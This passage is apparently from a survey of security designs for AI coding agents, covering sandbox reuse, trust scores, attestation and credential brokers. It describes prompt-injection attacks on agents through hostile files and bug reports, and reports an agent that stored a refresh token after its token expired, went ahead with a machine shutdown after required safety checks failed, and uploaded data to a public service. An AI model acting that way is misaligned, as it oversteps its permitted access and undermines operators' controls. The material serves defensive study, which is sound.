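The case for keeping environments depends on how crowded the host is, because idle environments take up memory. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent whose sandbox used 469 MB during a burst of activity and still held about 150 MB while the agent waited. They ran the same recorded tasks under different policies, first one at a time and then 20 at once. Keeping the sandbox between actions was faster with one task because nothing needed rebuilding, but with 20, idle sandboxes filled the host's memory and the resulting slowdown wiped out the advantage.

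TenonAgent keeps the agent's history in a controller outside the sandbox and its files in a persistent workspace. It can then destroy the sandbox between two actions and rebuild it later if the last action meets three conditions. The action must have recorded its logical state outside the sandbox and saved every file needed for the rebuild. Also, nothing still needed can exist only in a running program or open connection, such as a background server or an open shell session.

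TenonAgent uses fixed checks, not a language model, to determine whether an action qualifies. It writes and validates a recovery record before it destroys a sandbox, and if any step fails, it keeps the sandbox. When memory is plentiful, TenonAgent keeps idle sandboxes running, even if they are eligible for release. As memory runs short, it releases the eligible ones, and when memory is nearly exhausted, it also stops admitting new actions.

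Zhang and colleagues tested TenonAgent on software repair, scientific data analysis and agent training tasks, using Docker containers and Firecracker microVMs. The baselines were ordinary Linux, fixed low and high limits on simultaneous tasks, and two existing schedulers. Failed tasks went back into the queue, so the measured times include retries. TenonAgent completed every task in bursts that demanded up to 8.6 times the available memory. It was up to 5.5 times faster than unmanaged execution and 5 to 37 times faster than the existing schedulers. If those figures all refer to completion time, at least one scheduler did worse than no management at all. The results don't show how much the release rule contributes, because the system also predicts memory use and slows down sandboxes that use too many resources.

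The rule is the wrong test for security because it checks that a rebuild will lose nothing the agent needs, and a malicious file in the workspace passes that check as easily as a useful one.

### The repair again, on a persistent disk

Suppose the agent from the earlier example fixes its failing test in a persistent directory like AgentCore's. It pushes the branch and the microVM shuts down. The next day the developer asks the same session for a second fix. No programs from the day before are running, but the new microVM's directory contains:

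- The repository, with its history and any unfinished edits. This includes Git's hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. If an attacker altered one on the first day, Git may run it on the second.
- The installed packages. The agent can run the tests immediately, and any malicious package runs with them.
- Build output and test caches, which save time but may contain outdated or altered code.
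- The earlier conversation, if the developer follows AWS's sample code, which stores it in the same directory. The agent has a record of what it did, including any hostile sentence it read.
- Any key or token that a program wrote to a file there.

The developer kept the disk for all of these except the stray keys. The operator can't make the second task safe by deleting the files that task doesn't need, because some of the files it needs may be dangerous.

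### Confining reuse to one user or project

The usual defence is to limit each environment to one user or project. In AgentCore's session storage, for example, no session can read another's files, so a malicious package in one developer's workspace cannot reach another customer's workspace through the storage.

Reusing an environment only for the same user or project limits whom an attacker can harm, but the attacker can still wait in the environment for a more valuable job from that user or project.

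Persistent environments also have to keep each user's data separate. AgentCore customers must match session IDs to users themselves, and persistent storage makes a mix-up more serious. A request with the wrong ID can restore another user's files at any time within the 14-day retention period, even after that user's microVM has shut down. For the strongest protection, AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* recommends giving each user or group of users a separate AWS identity for calling the agent.

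Agents that share a long-lived machine are also exposed to each other. AWS warns that any code on such a machine can read the credentials of every agent there. If one agent reads bug reports from the public and another can push code, an attacker could mislead the first agent with a hostile bug report and gain the second agent's right to push. AWS advises customers not to run agents with different permissions in the same session. That advice seems to conflict with the example AWS used to launch the feature, in which several specialised agents share a directory for code, tests, documentation and security files. Specialised agents usually need different permissions.

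## The case for assessing trust before provisioning

The agent receives the private repository whether the operator creates a new environment or reuses an old one. People who want to assess trust first think the decision to hand over the repository matters most, because an operator can delete an environment or cancel a token but can't recover source code that an agent has already sent to a stranger. They therefore argue that an operator should hand over files, network access and credentials only after seeing evidence that the agent can be trusted with them.

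The evidence used to assess trust can take two forms. A trust score summarises how an agent has behaved, and operators use it to predict what the agent will do next. Attestation is signed evidence of which software an environment is running. It involves no prediction, and an agent with no history can pass an attestation check.

### Four components in one number

Huang and colleagues base their scheme on a score. They call it a trust-adaptive runtime, meaning that the restrictions on an agent tighten as its score falls and loosen as it rises. The score is a weighted sum:

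$$T = \alpha B + \beta R + \gamma H + \delta C$$

- *B* is the behavioural score, which measures how closely the agent's recent actions match the expected ones.
- *R* is its reputation, based on assessments by its peers.
- *H* is its historical performance.
- *C* is its compliance with policies and regulations.

Operators choose the four weights, which add up to 1, and the paper recommends no values. The weighted total decays over time if no new evidence of good behaviour arrives.

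Only *B* has a formula of its own. The system takes the agent's last *w* actions, rates how similar each one is to the expected action, and averages the ratings:

$$B = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \text{similarity}(\text{action}_j, \text{expected}_j)$$

An average is a poor way to detect a rare event. Suppose the four weights are equal, the window covers 100 actions, and an agent takes 99 ordinary actions before sending a private repository to a stranger. Even if the system rates that action at zero, *B* falls only from 1 to 0.99, which lowers the total by 0.0025. An agent with a score of 0.9 would drop to 0.8975 and still meet the paper's sample access rule, which requires a score above 0.8. A window of ten actions would make the drop ten times larger, but an agent could then restore its score with ten good actions.

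The design also includes anomaly detection and policy checks, which might catch the theft. If they did, the score would have contributed little to stopping the agent.

Huang and colleagues don't specify the similarity function, and it would be hard to write one for a coding agent. An agent that only books meetings has a short list of expected actions. A coding agent may need software that nobody listed, like the Java runtime in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task. Installing a malicious package would look much the same from outside. A lenient function would approve both installations, and a strict one would penalise the agent for installing software it needed.

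The prototype avoids this problem by using a language model, Google's Gemini, to score an agent based on its past activity. A language model can assess actions that nobody listed in advance. But if the activity record includes text that the agent read, text that misled the agent could also mislead Gemini. The paper doesn't report testing this or the trust-adaptive runtime as a whole.

The paper does report an accuracy figure for one related component, a behavioural fingerprint. The fingerprint describes an agent's decisions, communication style, use of resources and timing, and a large departure from the usual pattern triggers extra identity checks. The paper gives an accuracy of 98.3% for a compressed version of this comparison, but doesn't describe the test data. Suppose the comparison correctly classifies 98.3% of compromised sessions and 98.3% of sound ones, and that 10 sessions in 10,000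 are compromised. It would catch nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag about 170 sound sessions, so 17 of every 18 alarms would be false. This many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent prove its identity again, but not if it cancels a developer's job.

### The containment formula

The runtime converts the score into a containment level:

$$\text{Containment} = C_{max}(1 - T) + C_{min}$$

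$C_{max}$ and $C_{min}$ are meant to be the highest and lowest levels. If they are 10 and 2, an agent with a score of 0.9 gets 10 × 0.1 + 2 = 3, but an agent with a score of 0 gets 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, which is above the stated maximum.

The formula exceeds the maximum whenever the score is below $C_{min}/C_{max}$, which is 0.2 here, so the error affects exactly the agents that most need containing. If a programmer has defined restrictions only up to level 10, level 12 corresponds to nothing, and what happens next depends on how the software handles an invalid value. Capping the result at 10 would be safe, but it would treat every agent with a score below 0.2 alike. A small change keeps the whole range within its limits:

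$$\text{Containment} = C_{min} + (C_{max} - C_{min})(1 - T)$$

| Trust score | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 12 | 10 |

Huang and colleagues list measures that stricter containment may involve: less access to outside services, closer monitoring, mandatory approval for sensitive operations, and isolation from other agents. They don't say which measures apply at each corrected level. The level can change gradually, but many permissions are all-or-nothing, such as the right to push to a repository. The operator therefore has to choose the level at which an agent loses that right, and this choice matters more than the formula.

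The paper's testing tool has a target that an attack should change the score of the agent carrying it out by no more than 0.15, or 1.2 levels out of 10 in the corrected formula. This limit helps when an attacker is trying to inflate an agent's score or ruin a sound agent's score. But an agent that has just carried out an attack would also keep most of its score. It could fall from 0.9 to 0.75, which would fail the sample access rule, or from 0.97 to 0.82, which would pass.

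### Agents with no record

A new agent has no past behaviour, reputation or performance history. With equal weights and perfect compliance, its score could be at most 0.25, which gives it a containment level of 8. At that level it probably couldn't access private code, so it couldn't build a record of handling it well. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design and suggest probation, or verification by several parties, for future work.

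Probation might mean letting a new agent repair public repositories first. That would test the agent's competence more than its handling of secrets, because a public repository shouldn't contain any.

A generous starting score creates a different problem, because an attacker can escape an agent's bad record by abandoning its identity and registering a new one. In this architecture, a registration authority checks an agent's identity and abilities before the agent can enter the shared directory, so a strict authority could make registering again slow or expensive.

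If a developer replaces the language model behind an agent, the agent's record describes a model it no longer uses. Agent names in the proposed directory include a version number, so an operator could score each version separately, but then every update would produce another agent with no record.

Peer assessments could fill part of the gap, but agents with the same owner could praise one another. The proposed reputation system uses cryptography to confirm that feedback is authentic, but a signature can only prove who gave a rating, not that the rating is honest. The design also lets trust pass along a chain, so if agent A trusts B and B trusts C, A may give C some credit. The paper says that careful controls will keep this from inflating scores, but does not explain what they are.

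### Agents with a good record

An attacker could also earn a high score through honest work. Suppose someone offers an agent that repairs bugs well for six months, reaches a score of 0.95, and then steals the first valuable repository it receives. The plan requires six months of good work, but the attacker would be paid for it. Huang and colleagues propose small payments for agents that maintain good security and higher prices for trusted ones, which would increase the attacker's income during that time.

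They also propose security bonds, which are deposits that an agent forfeits if it behaves maliciously. A bond worth more than the data could deter a patient thief. It would do little against an outsider who hijacks a well-behaved agent, because the agent's owner, not the outsider, would lose the deposit.

Hijacking is the more relevant threat in the repair example. The agent has no plan to betray anyone and may have completed a thousand repairs without incident before it opens a file containing a hostile instruction. The operator can use its record to predict how it will behave on similar repositories, but if none of the earlier ones contained such an instruction, the record is almost no help in this case. One of the paper's theorems states that scores settle at stable values, but the proof assumes that the agent behaves consistently, and prompt injection violates that assumption.

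Scores are better at detecting agents that routinely cause trouble, such as a badly configured agent that keeps opening files outside its task. Agents in the AgentS4D tests often behaved unsafely under attack. If some combinations of model and harness do much worse than others, operators would want to know before giving one access to a private repository. They could learn this from a standard test, though, without keeping a running score for each agent.

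### Who decides that a task is high-risk

Huang and colleagues reserve new environments for "high-risk" tasks, but they don't specify who decides which tasks qualify. If the agent decides, it could be misled into describing a dangerous task as routine and stay in an environment that may still contain malicious files from an earlier task.

A person could classify tasks instead, but people tend to judge tasks by their descriptions. Fixing a failing test, for example, combines all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, even though its description sounds harmless.

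Classifying a task by what its environment can reach would be safer. An administrator could use the architecture's existing policy language to write and sign a rule that treats any environment with all three ingredients as high-risk, and the control plane could apply it without consulting the agent. But this rule would classify most coding jobs on private repositories as high-risk. The operator would then create a new environment for nearly all of them, and the risk assessment would save very little.

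### How a machine proves what it is running

Attestation avoids the problem of missing history because it checks software, and new software can pass as easily as old. The procedure has four steps:

1. A developer builds an image of the approved software and records its reference measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short value that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* starts the process here, with a machine image built specially for attestation. When a machine boots, a protected component measures the software as it loads.
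2. Whoever holds the secret sends the machine a random number, called a nonce. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a report from a sound machine and present it later on behalf of a compromised one.
3. The holder of the secret checks the signature and compares the measurements with a policy. In AWS's key management service, KMS, this policy is attached to the key. AWS explains that KMS allows a request only if the measurements match the reference values there.
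4. The service releases the key in a form that only the attested environment can read. According to AWS, the signed document includes a public key, and KMS uses it to encrypt its answer. Only the environment has the matching private key, so anyone who intercepts the answer gets unreadable data.

The last step enforces the check, because the environment can't decrypt the customer's data without the key. No operator has to notice a failed check and act on it. If the developer in the repair example stores the repository encrypted, a machine with altered software receives only the encrypted copy.

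This assessment can't come before all provisioning, because a machine has to start before it can be measured. The operator first creates an environment without secrets, then assesses it, and then adds the data and credentials. The six-stage sequence would therefore need a small change for attestation.

The same method can protect a disk that an operator keeps between tasks. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (All Systems Go!, 2026), a conference talk abstract, describes a virtual machine that encrypts its disk with a random key on first boot and stores the key with a separate service. On later boots, the service releases the key only after verifying the machine's identity, so a host administrator who copies the disk can't read it. But if the check covers only the boot software, it won't detect a malicious package that an earlier task installed in the workspace, and the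 service will still release the key.

### Omega: attesting the agent and its model

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that applies attestation to AI agents. Omega combines confidential virtual machines, built with AMD's SEV-SNP, with Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which can also protect their own memory. An ordinary confidential virtual machine does not protect the graphics processor, so the host could read the model and the text the model is processing.

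Omega's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the software that runs the cloud's virtual machines, the host's operating system, the network, the storage and the scheduler. Omega also treats every model, tool and cooperating agent as untrusted until it has measured or authenticated them. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that each component behaves according to its measurement, and they don't defend against its later compromise. They also exclude physical attacks, attempts to stop the service, and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing.

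Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own would be the simplest design, but in Omega's tests such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one server. The processor's privilege levels separate the agents from the software that supervises them, and that software keeps the agents out of one another's memory.

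A user first sends a nonce to the platform. The hardware's signed report includes the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's own report, and a hash of a newly created public key. The user checks the reports and agrees on an encryption key with the platform. This happens once. Omega also measures the agent's code, the model and any add-ons the first time it loads them, and keeps the results. For each later task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the answer. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

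Before the task, the user has strong evidence that a genuine Omega platform is running, but has to rely on that platform to fetch the right agent from its registry. The report on the agent itself arrives with the answer, after the task has ended. If it shows the wrong model, the user can reject the answer, but that model has already processed the data.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega platform computed the answer, even if an attacker can read, change or drop any message on the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to its registry.

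The performance tests ran on a server with two 96-core AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and one H100. Agents running a small Llama 3.1 model carried out web tasks such as processing orders and posting on social media. The comparison systems gave each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or confidential virtual machine.

| Measure | Omega against containers | Omega against ordinary virtual machines | Omega against confidential virtual machines |
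|---|---|---|---|
| Time per turn of a task | 36% longer on average | 7% longer on average | 5–20% shorter |
| Start-up | 3.3 times slower | 65 times faster | 181 times faster |
| Peak memory with many agents | 1.54 GiB more | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |

Starting an agent in Omega takes about a tenth of a second. Attesting the platform, the model and the agent for the first time adds about 25 seconds, though Omega can avoid much of that later by reusing reports. The added time is easy to accept for someone who has already decided to use confidential computing, but a developer who uses ordinary containers would notice it.

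All these figures come from a prototype that lacks the privilege levels, and the tests also left out the measured boot that links the hardware's report to the rest of the software. Bodea and colleagues measured how long the processor takes to switch between levels and estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate may well be right, but the levels' security in Omega has not yet been tested against a hostile agent.

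### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS has put a similar check into a commercial product, Nitro Sandboxes, which lets customers run each container workload in its own microVM. Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, dates its launch to 9 November 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, explains that these microVMs run beside the customer's main virtual machine rather than inside it. AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, keeps them apart.

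Container customers can choose between two modes. Isolated mode protects the host and neighbouring workloads from a compromised sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators, and it supports attestation before secrets are released. Cross reports that KMS releases decryption keys in this mode only when the hypervisor can prove which code is running. In its published account of attested requests to KMS, AWS names two other products, Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM, and lists the supported operations, including decrypting data and generating new keys.

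According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), a Kubernetes user turns on Nitro Sandboxes with a single setting and pays nothing extra. But AWS allows at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and customers get half the computing power on machines whose processors run two threads per core. A job that needs a lot of computing power could therefore cost more on those machines.

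Sandboxes also can't use a graphics processor directly. A large language model normally needs one, so the model would usually run elsewhere and the attestation would cover only the harness and tools inside the sandbox. For the repair, the developer could confirm that the approved harness is running before releasing the private code. The developer would still have to trust whoever runs the model, because the model also reads much of that code. Omega's main advantage for a customer with very sensitive data is that it measures the model too.

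### The right software can still do the wrong thing

A matching measurement proves that the environment loaded software from an approved list, but not that the software is safe. The list could include an engine with known flaws, such as the outdated version that arrakis used, and that engine would pass every check.

A measurement also does not predict what an agent will do with the text it reads. Suppose the developer attests the harness, the model and the tools before releasing the repository to the agent. The agent then reads a hostile sentence in one of the files and pushes a sabotaged fix. A second attestation immediately afterwards could give the same result, because the attack changed the agent's instructions but not its programs.

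Confidential hardware can't directly control an agent's behaviour, as Bodea and colleagues acknowledge, so Omega also checks each tool call and message against a policy. The checks run outside the agent, where it can't alter them. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and an injected instruction claims that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule that permits only one purchase stops the second order. In another, an injected instruction tells the agent to add 1,000 to any payment, but the policy requires the agent to ask the user before transferring money.

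Rules like these work well when someone can say in advance which actions are wrong, such as buying two guitars when the limit is one. But an agent that sabotages a fix breaks no such rule, because it has permission to edit files and push a branch, and it uses the same tools as it would for a good fix. Attestation can confirm that the platform enforced the developer's policy, but not that the policy was adequate.

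### Treating every environment as hostile

Some developers would skip the assessment, because an operator who assumes every environment is hostile and restricts it accordingly doesn't need to work out which ones deserve trust. An AWS reference design for running Agent Sandbox follows this approach. It treats uploaded scripts, commands written by a model and tool calls caused by prompt injection as untrusted code. Regardless of the agent's record, it runs this code under gVisor and blocks connections to any domain that isn't on an approved list.

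This solves several problems with trust scores. New agents face no disadvantage, an attacker gains nothing by behaving well at first, and nobody has to define an expected action. It also addresses prompt injection, because the restrictions are already in place when an agent with a high trust score reads a hostile file.

Treating the environment as hostile doesn't remove the need to decide what each environment may have. The repair requires private code, and an operator who really regarded the environment as hostile wouldn't put private code in it. Someone has to decide whether the task justifies the risk. That decision can depend on the task and the person requesting it, as GitHub's write-access rule does, without estimating the agent's character. Even the AWS design makes the sandbox prove its identity before it can use AWS's model service. Keeping credentials outside the environment would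 reduce what a thief could take, but the agent would still need the code.

Strict isolation of the agent also doesn't stop the host from reading a customer's repository. A customer who fears this needs a confidential machine, and needs to confirm through attestation that it is confidential before sending it anything. A customer who already trusts the cloud provider has much less reason to require attestation.

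An operator who still wants to use trust scores can limit how much depends on them. The corrected containment formula gives an agent with a perfect score the minimum level of restriction, and the operator can set that minimum as if the agent had just been hijacked. For the repair, even the most trusted agent would then get access to only one repository, one branch and a short list of network addresses. A poor record could add restrictions, such as human approval before each push. A falsely high score would do limited damage because it could not remove the basic restrictions. The drawback is that an agent would gain very little from good behaviour, which makes the work of calculating the score harder to justify.

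## The case for keeping credentials outside the environment

An attacker who takes over the agent in the repair example gains a computer and the right to push to a private repository. The operator may destroy the computer within the hour, but a copied token can keep working. People who want to keep credentials outside the environment therefore care most about the agent's authority. They expect that someone will eventually take over an environment, so they try to keep secrets worth stealing out of it. Nobody then has to find and delete a secret when the task ends, even if the operator keeps the disk.

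Many developers don't keep credentials outside the agent's environment. Coding agents run command-line tools with all of the user's permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% of whom ran them in a sandbox. *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* (Merikan, 2026) suggests asking an agent to list every credential it can find without printing the values. The agent usually names the common environment variables and a few directories. A sandbox alone doesn't keep credentials away from an agent, because an agent in a microVM still has every key that somebody gave it, as Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out.

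### Three ways to let the agent push a branch

The simplest design puts a long-lived key in an environment variable. The developer creates a GitHub token, perhaps one that covers all their repositories for a year, and saves it in the environment's settings. The control plane copies it into the machine during provisioning, and Git sends it with the push. Programs normally inherit the variables of whatever started them, so a malicious package can read the key and send it to an attacker, who can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains that the service at the other end can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else with the same key.

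A short-lived token reduces the damage from theft. When the task starts, the control plane obtains a token that covers one repository and expires in, say, an hour, and places it in the environment. A malicious package can still copy the token, and the thief can download a private repository in much less than an hour. But the thief can't use the token to open the developer's other repositories or to regain access after it expires.

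Short-lived credentials can cause problems of their own. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. When the agent's GitHub token expired during the test, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its disk, including a refresh token, which can be exchanged for further tokens. Without any attack, the expiry had prompted the agent to store a more durable credential in the place the designers were trying to keep free of credentials.

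With a credential broker, the real token never enters the environment:

1. The operator gives the broker the real token and a list of destinations that may receive it. The environment gets a placeholder, a random string that is worthless elsewhere.
2. Git sends its push through the broker, with the placeholder where the token would normally go.
3. The broker decrypts the request, checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the token, encrypts the request again and forwards it. As Warski (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat*, notes, the environment needs custom certificates for this, because it has to accept an encrypted connection that ends at the broker.
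4. GitHub receives an ordinary push. The broker returns the answer, ideally after removing any copy of the token from it.

| Design | What a malicious package can copy | Where the copy works | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an environment variable | The real key | Anywhere | Somebody cancels it |
| Short-lived token for one task | The real token | Anywhere, but only for one repository | It expires |
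| Placeholder and broker | The placeholder | Only through the broker | The broker stops accepting it |

A malicious package inside the environment can still use the placeholder to do anything the real token permits at the listed destinations. If the broker holds a developer's year-long token for every repository, the package can reach every repository while the task runs. An operator therefore does better to combine the two designs by giving the broker a short-lived, narrow token.

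### Where the first credential comes from

A service that issues short-lived tokens has to know which environment is requesting one. An environment normally proves its identity with a credential, but a new environment doesn't have one. If the operator solves this by putting a permanent key in the image, a thief will take that key and use it to request tokens.

Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. Their answer is to separate the identity that authenticates the workload, meaning the running machine or program, from the authority to act. A cloud platform knows which machines it has started, so it can vouch for each one without asking it for a secret. In the repair example, it might confirm only that this is the machine for job 4172. The token service then looks up who requested the job, whether that developer has write access, and whether the operator's policy lets the agent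 push. If everything is in order, it issues a token for the one repository. Someone who stole the proof of identity could obtain at most what job 4172 was entitled to. (Attested key release adds a check of the software that the machine is running.)

Microsoft explains that when Azure SRE Agent connects to another company's cloud, trust settings determine which identity can log in, and that cloud's own access rules separately determine what the identity can reach.

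This works less well on a developer's laptop, where no cloud platform can confirm the environment's identity. Surapani and colleagues list proof of identity outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem. A broker on the same laptop can avoid this problem if every environment has a private channel to the broker, because the channel identifies which environment sent a request. The broker still needs the real credentials, but a person can supply them somewhere the agent's code doesn't run.

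### A credential for fifteen minutes and one job

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, show how narrow a credential can be. In their example, a temporary agent has to transform some data with one particular tool. The workflow engine that started the agent issues it a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about what the agent may do. It has these fields:

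| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Type | A pass for access to a tool |
| Issuer | The workflow engine |
| Validity | 14:30 to 14:45 on 2 October 2025 |
| Subject | Agent 77, an identity created for this task |
| Authorised tool | One running copy of the transformation tool |
| Allowed actions | `executeTransform` only |
| Input and output | One temporary storage location for each |
| Job | One job number |

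The agent sends the tool its identifier and the credential, along with a request with the job number, input location and settings. Software in front of the tool verifies both the identifier and the credential, then checks with a policy service whether this agent may perform this action, on this copy of the tool, for this job and this data, at this time.

The sample code leaves two gaps. The request has no field for the output location, so the tool can't check it, and the storage service would have to do so when the agent writes the result. The sample call also carries no signature from the agent, so a thief could use a copied credential until 14:45 unless verifying the identifier involves a signature. The framework gives each agent a private key that it could use to sign the call. Even without a signature, the thief would gain little, because the credential would only let them repeat one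 transformation of one set of data.

For the repair, the equivalent credential would name the repository, the branch and the right to push. The code host would have to support such credentials, or a gateway in front of it would have to translate them. Surapani and colleagues give only conceptual code, with no test results, and consider verifiable credentials immature for this use. They doubt that it is settled which issuers a service should trust, how revocations reach it, and how it should interpret the policies.

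### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* fully describes an open-source example of a broker. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card, and all its traffic passes through a proxy on the host. The operator ties each secret to exact host names and to one header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. The environment receives only a placeholder with 32 random characters. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret when it appears in the right header of a request to the right host.

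On the connections it reads, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else. It also blocks the real value, including in several common encodings, and removes it from responses, so a service that echoes the token shouldn't reveal it to the agent. By default, the proxy reads only unencrypted traffic and traffic to hosts that have their own secret. A placeholder could leave on another encrypted connection, but the recipient couldn't use it. Before the environment starts, the system also searches the workspace files, environment variables and command line for the secret's value, and stops if it finds it.

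Tracekit Box can handle the repair without giving the agent the right to push, even through a proxy. It leaves Git's directory out of the environment, so the agent edits plain files, and the changes come out as a patch. Software on the host gets approval for each file from a separate signing service before it writes anything. Changes to files that control automation, such as GitHub workflows, also need explicit consent. In the example workflow for GitHub, the agent runs in one job, where its only credential is a key for its model. A second job runs the code the agent wrote and holds no secrets, and a third holds the write token but runs no code from the repository.

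All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware, in 28.5 seconds. Two of them were scripted tests of secret handling, each covering a single case. In one, a test server received the real secret while the environment held only a placeholder. In the other, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header.

Fuzzing was more revealing, with nine findings from fifteen tests. Six were in the proxy, and all nine have since been fixed. In the most serious, a request inside an encrypted connection to a permitted host named a different website, and the proxy added the real secret anyway. If the receiving server forwarded requests according to the name inside them, it could have sent the secret to that website, while the signed record listed only the permitted host. Another flaw let certain responses through without redaction, so a server that echoed the secret could have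 shown it to the agent. These flaws were in the component meant to protect the secrets, and more may remain. Nobody has yet put a capable agent inside the environment and told it to get a key out, and the paper doesn't measure how much the proxy slows an agent down.

According to a table in *Tracekit Box*, other agent sandboxes, as typically deployed, don't keep keys outside the sandbox. That is too harsh on at least one of them, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which NVIDIA's own design combines with a credential proxy.

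### NVIDIA's and Microsoft's designs

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a reference design for companies. Each employee gets a virtual machine where agents run, and the employee's laptop only displays the work. In the first phase, the company allows connections only to approved network destinations and requires a person to approve any action that changes another system. The second phase adds OpenShell inside the machine and a proxy that holds the raw secrets, while the agent works with short-lived tokens. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the machine receives an identity with narrow permissions before any agent code starts.

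The machine belongs to a person rather than a task, so a token left on its disk could survive from one job to the next. The proxy is therefore more useful here than in an environment that lasts an hour, and leaving it to the second phase seems odd. NVIDIA advises keeping raw secrets out of the agent's process "wherever possible", but gives no test results.

Microsoft adopted a stricter rule after running Azure SRE Agent for a year. The original design put the harness, the credentials and the model's code on the same machine, so the agent could read the login procedure. Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a microVM and left the harness outside. Tools such as Git still request credentials in the usual way, but they receive an opaque handle, which a proxy exchanges for the real credential. According to Microsoft, each handle can be used only once, within one tool call, for one operation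 at one destination. A handle for pushing to one repository doesn't work for another repository or for a public snippet on the same site. Tracekit Box ties a secret only to a host and a header, so it relies on the token's own permissions to block those other uses.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't entirely match the engineers' account. One passage in the *security overview* describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process inside the microVM, where a hostile tool could copy it. In another, the proxy attaches the token and the tool never handles it. The same page describes credential theft as "structurally impossible", which could be true only of the second arrangement.

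The two accounts also differ on the default network setting. Mehta and Agarwal describe a boundary that blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's *network integration* lists "Unrestricted" as the default and recommends it only for short-lived development or test environments without sensitive data. A customer who has read only Mehta and Agarwal's account should check both points before relying on them.

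### Products for a developer's own computer

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison for the security company Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. They vary in how they isolate the agent. Prasakis classes Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox as microVMs, while nono restricts a process that shares the computer's own kernel.

Docker Sandboxes keeps keys in a proxy on the host. Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, used the proxy with a coding agent that Docker doesn't supply a template for, so the method isn't limited to agents Docker has prepared. nono gives each tool call its own limited authority and what Help Net Security calls a "phantom key". This approach is closer to Microsoft's handles than to a placeholder that lasts the whole session. An undated copy of the project's code, TNG's *nono*, carries a warning that the software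 is an early alpha and hasn't had a security audit for production use, though this may no longer be true of the current version.

Another option is to leave the agent outside and put only its commands in a sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that do this for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts. The harness calls the model from outside, so the key for the model does not need to enter the sandbox. A command that pushes a branch from inside the sandbox would still need a token or a broker.

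### Misusing a token that the agent never sees

A broker, like attestation, can't stop a misled agent from pushing a sabotaged fix, because the repository, branch and operation are all permitted. Azure SRE Agent made a comparable mistake without an attacker. Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine and released the hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Hiding the credential would not have prevented this, because the agent was authorized to perform the shutdown.

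The usual reply is to combine the broker with approval of individual actions. Currently, a person must approve every change that Azure SRE Agent proposes, and the system blocks deletions outright. Mehta and Agarwal find this safe but too blunt, because a person who approves everything is still doing the operator's job. They are building a separate guard that scores the operation, its target and how current the evidence is, and they describe this as the least settled part of the design. For the repair, the approval could be an ordinary code review before anyone merges the branch, but this protects the repository only if the reviewer notices the sabotage.

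A broker also does little to protect the data in the environment. Azure SRE Agent once had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free public text-recognition service. The upload needed no credential, and only a network rule could have stopped it. Network rules would still allow a leak through GitHub, because the agent must be able to reach it and a thief can open an account there. The thief could plant an instruction that contains their own token and tells the agent to push the private code to their repository. Tracekit Box looks for its placeholders and known secrets, but the paper describes no check for a token that an attacker supplies.

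Some secrets enter the environment inside the files an agent works on. Azure SRE Agent found a credential that a customer had committed to a repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads them. Tracekit Box leaves out files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env` files and SSH keys, but a password in the middle of an ordinary source file would get in unless the operator had already registered it as a secret.

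### The broker as a target

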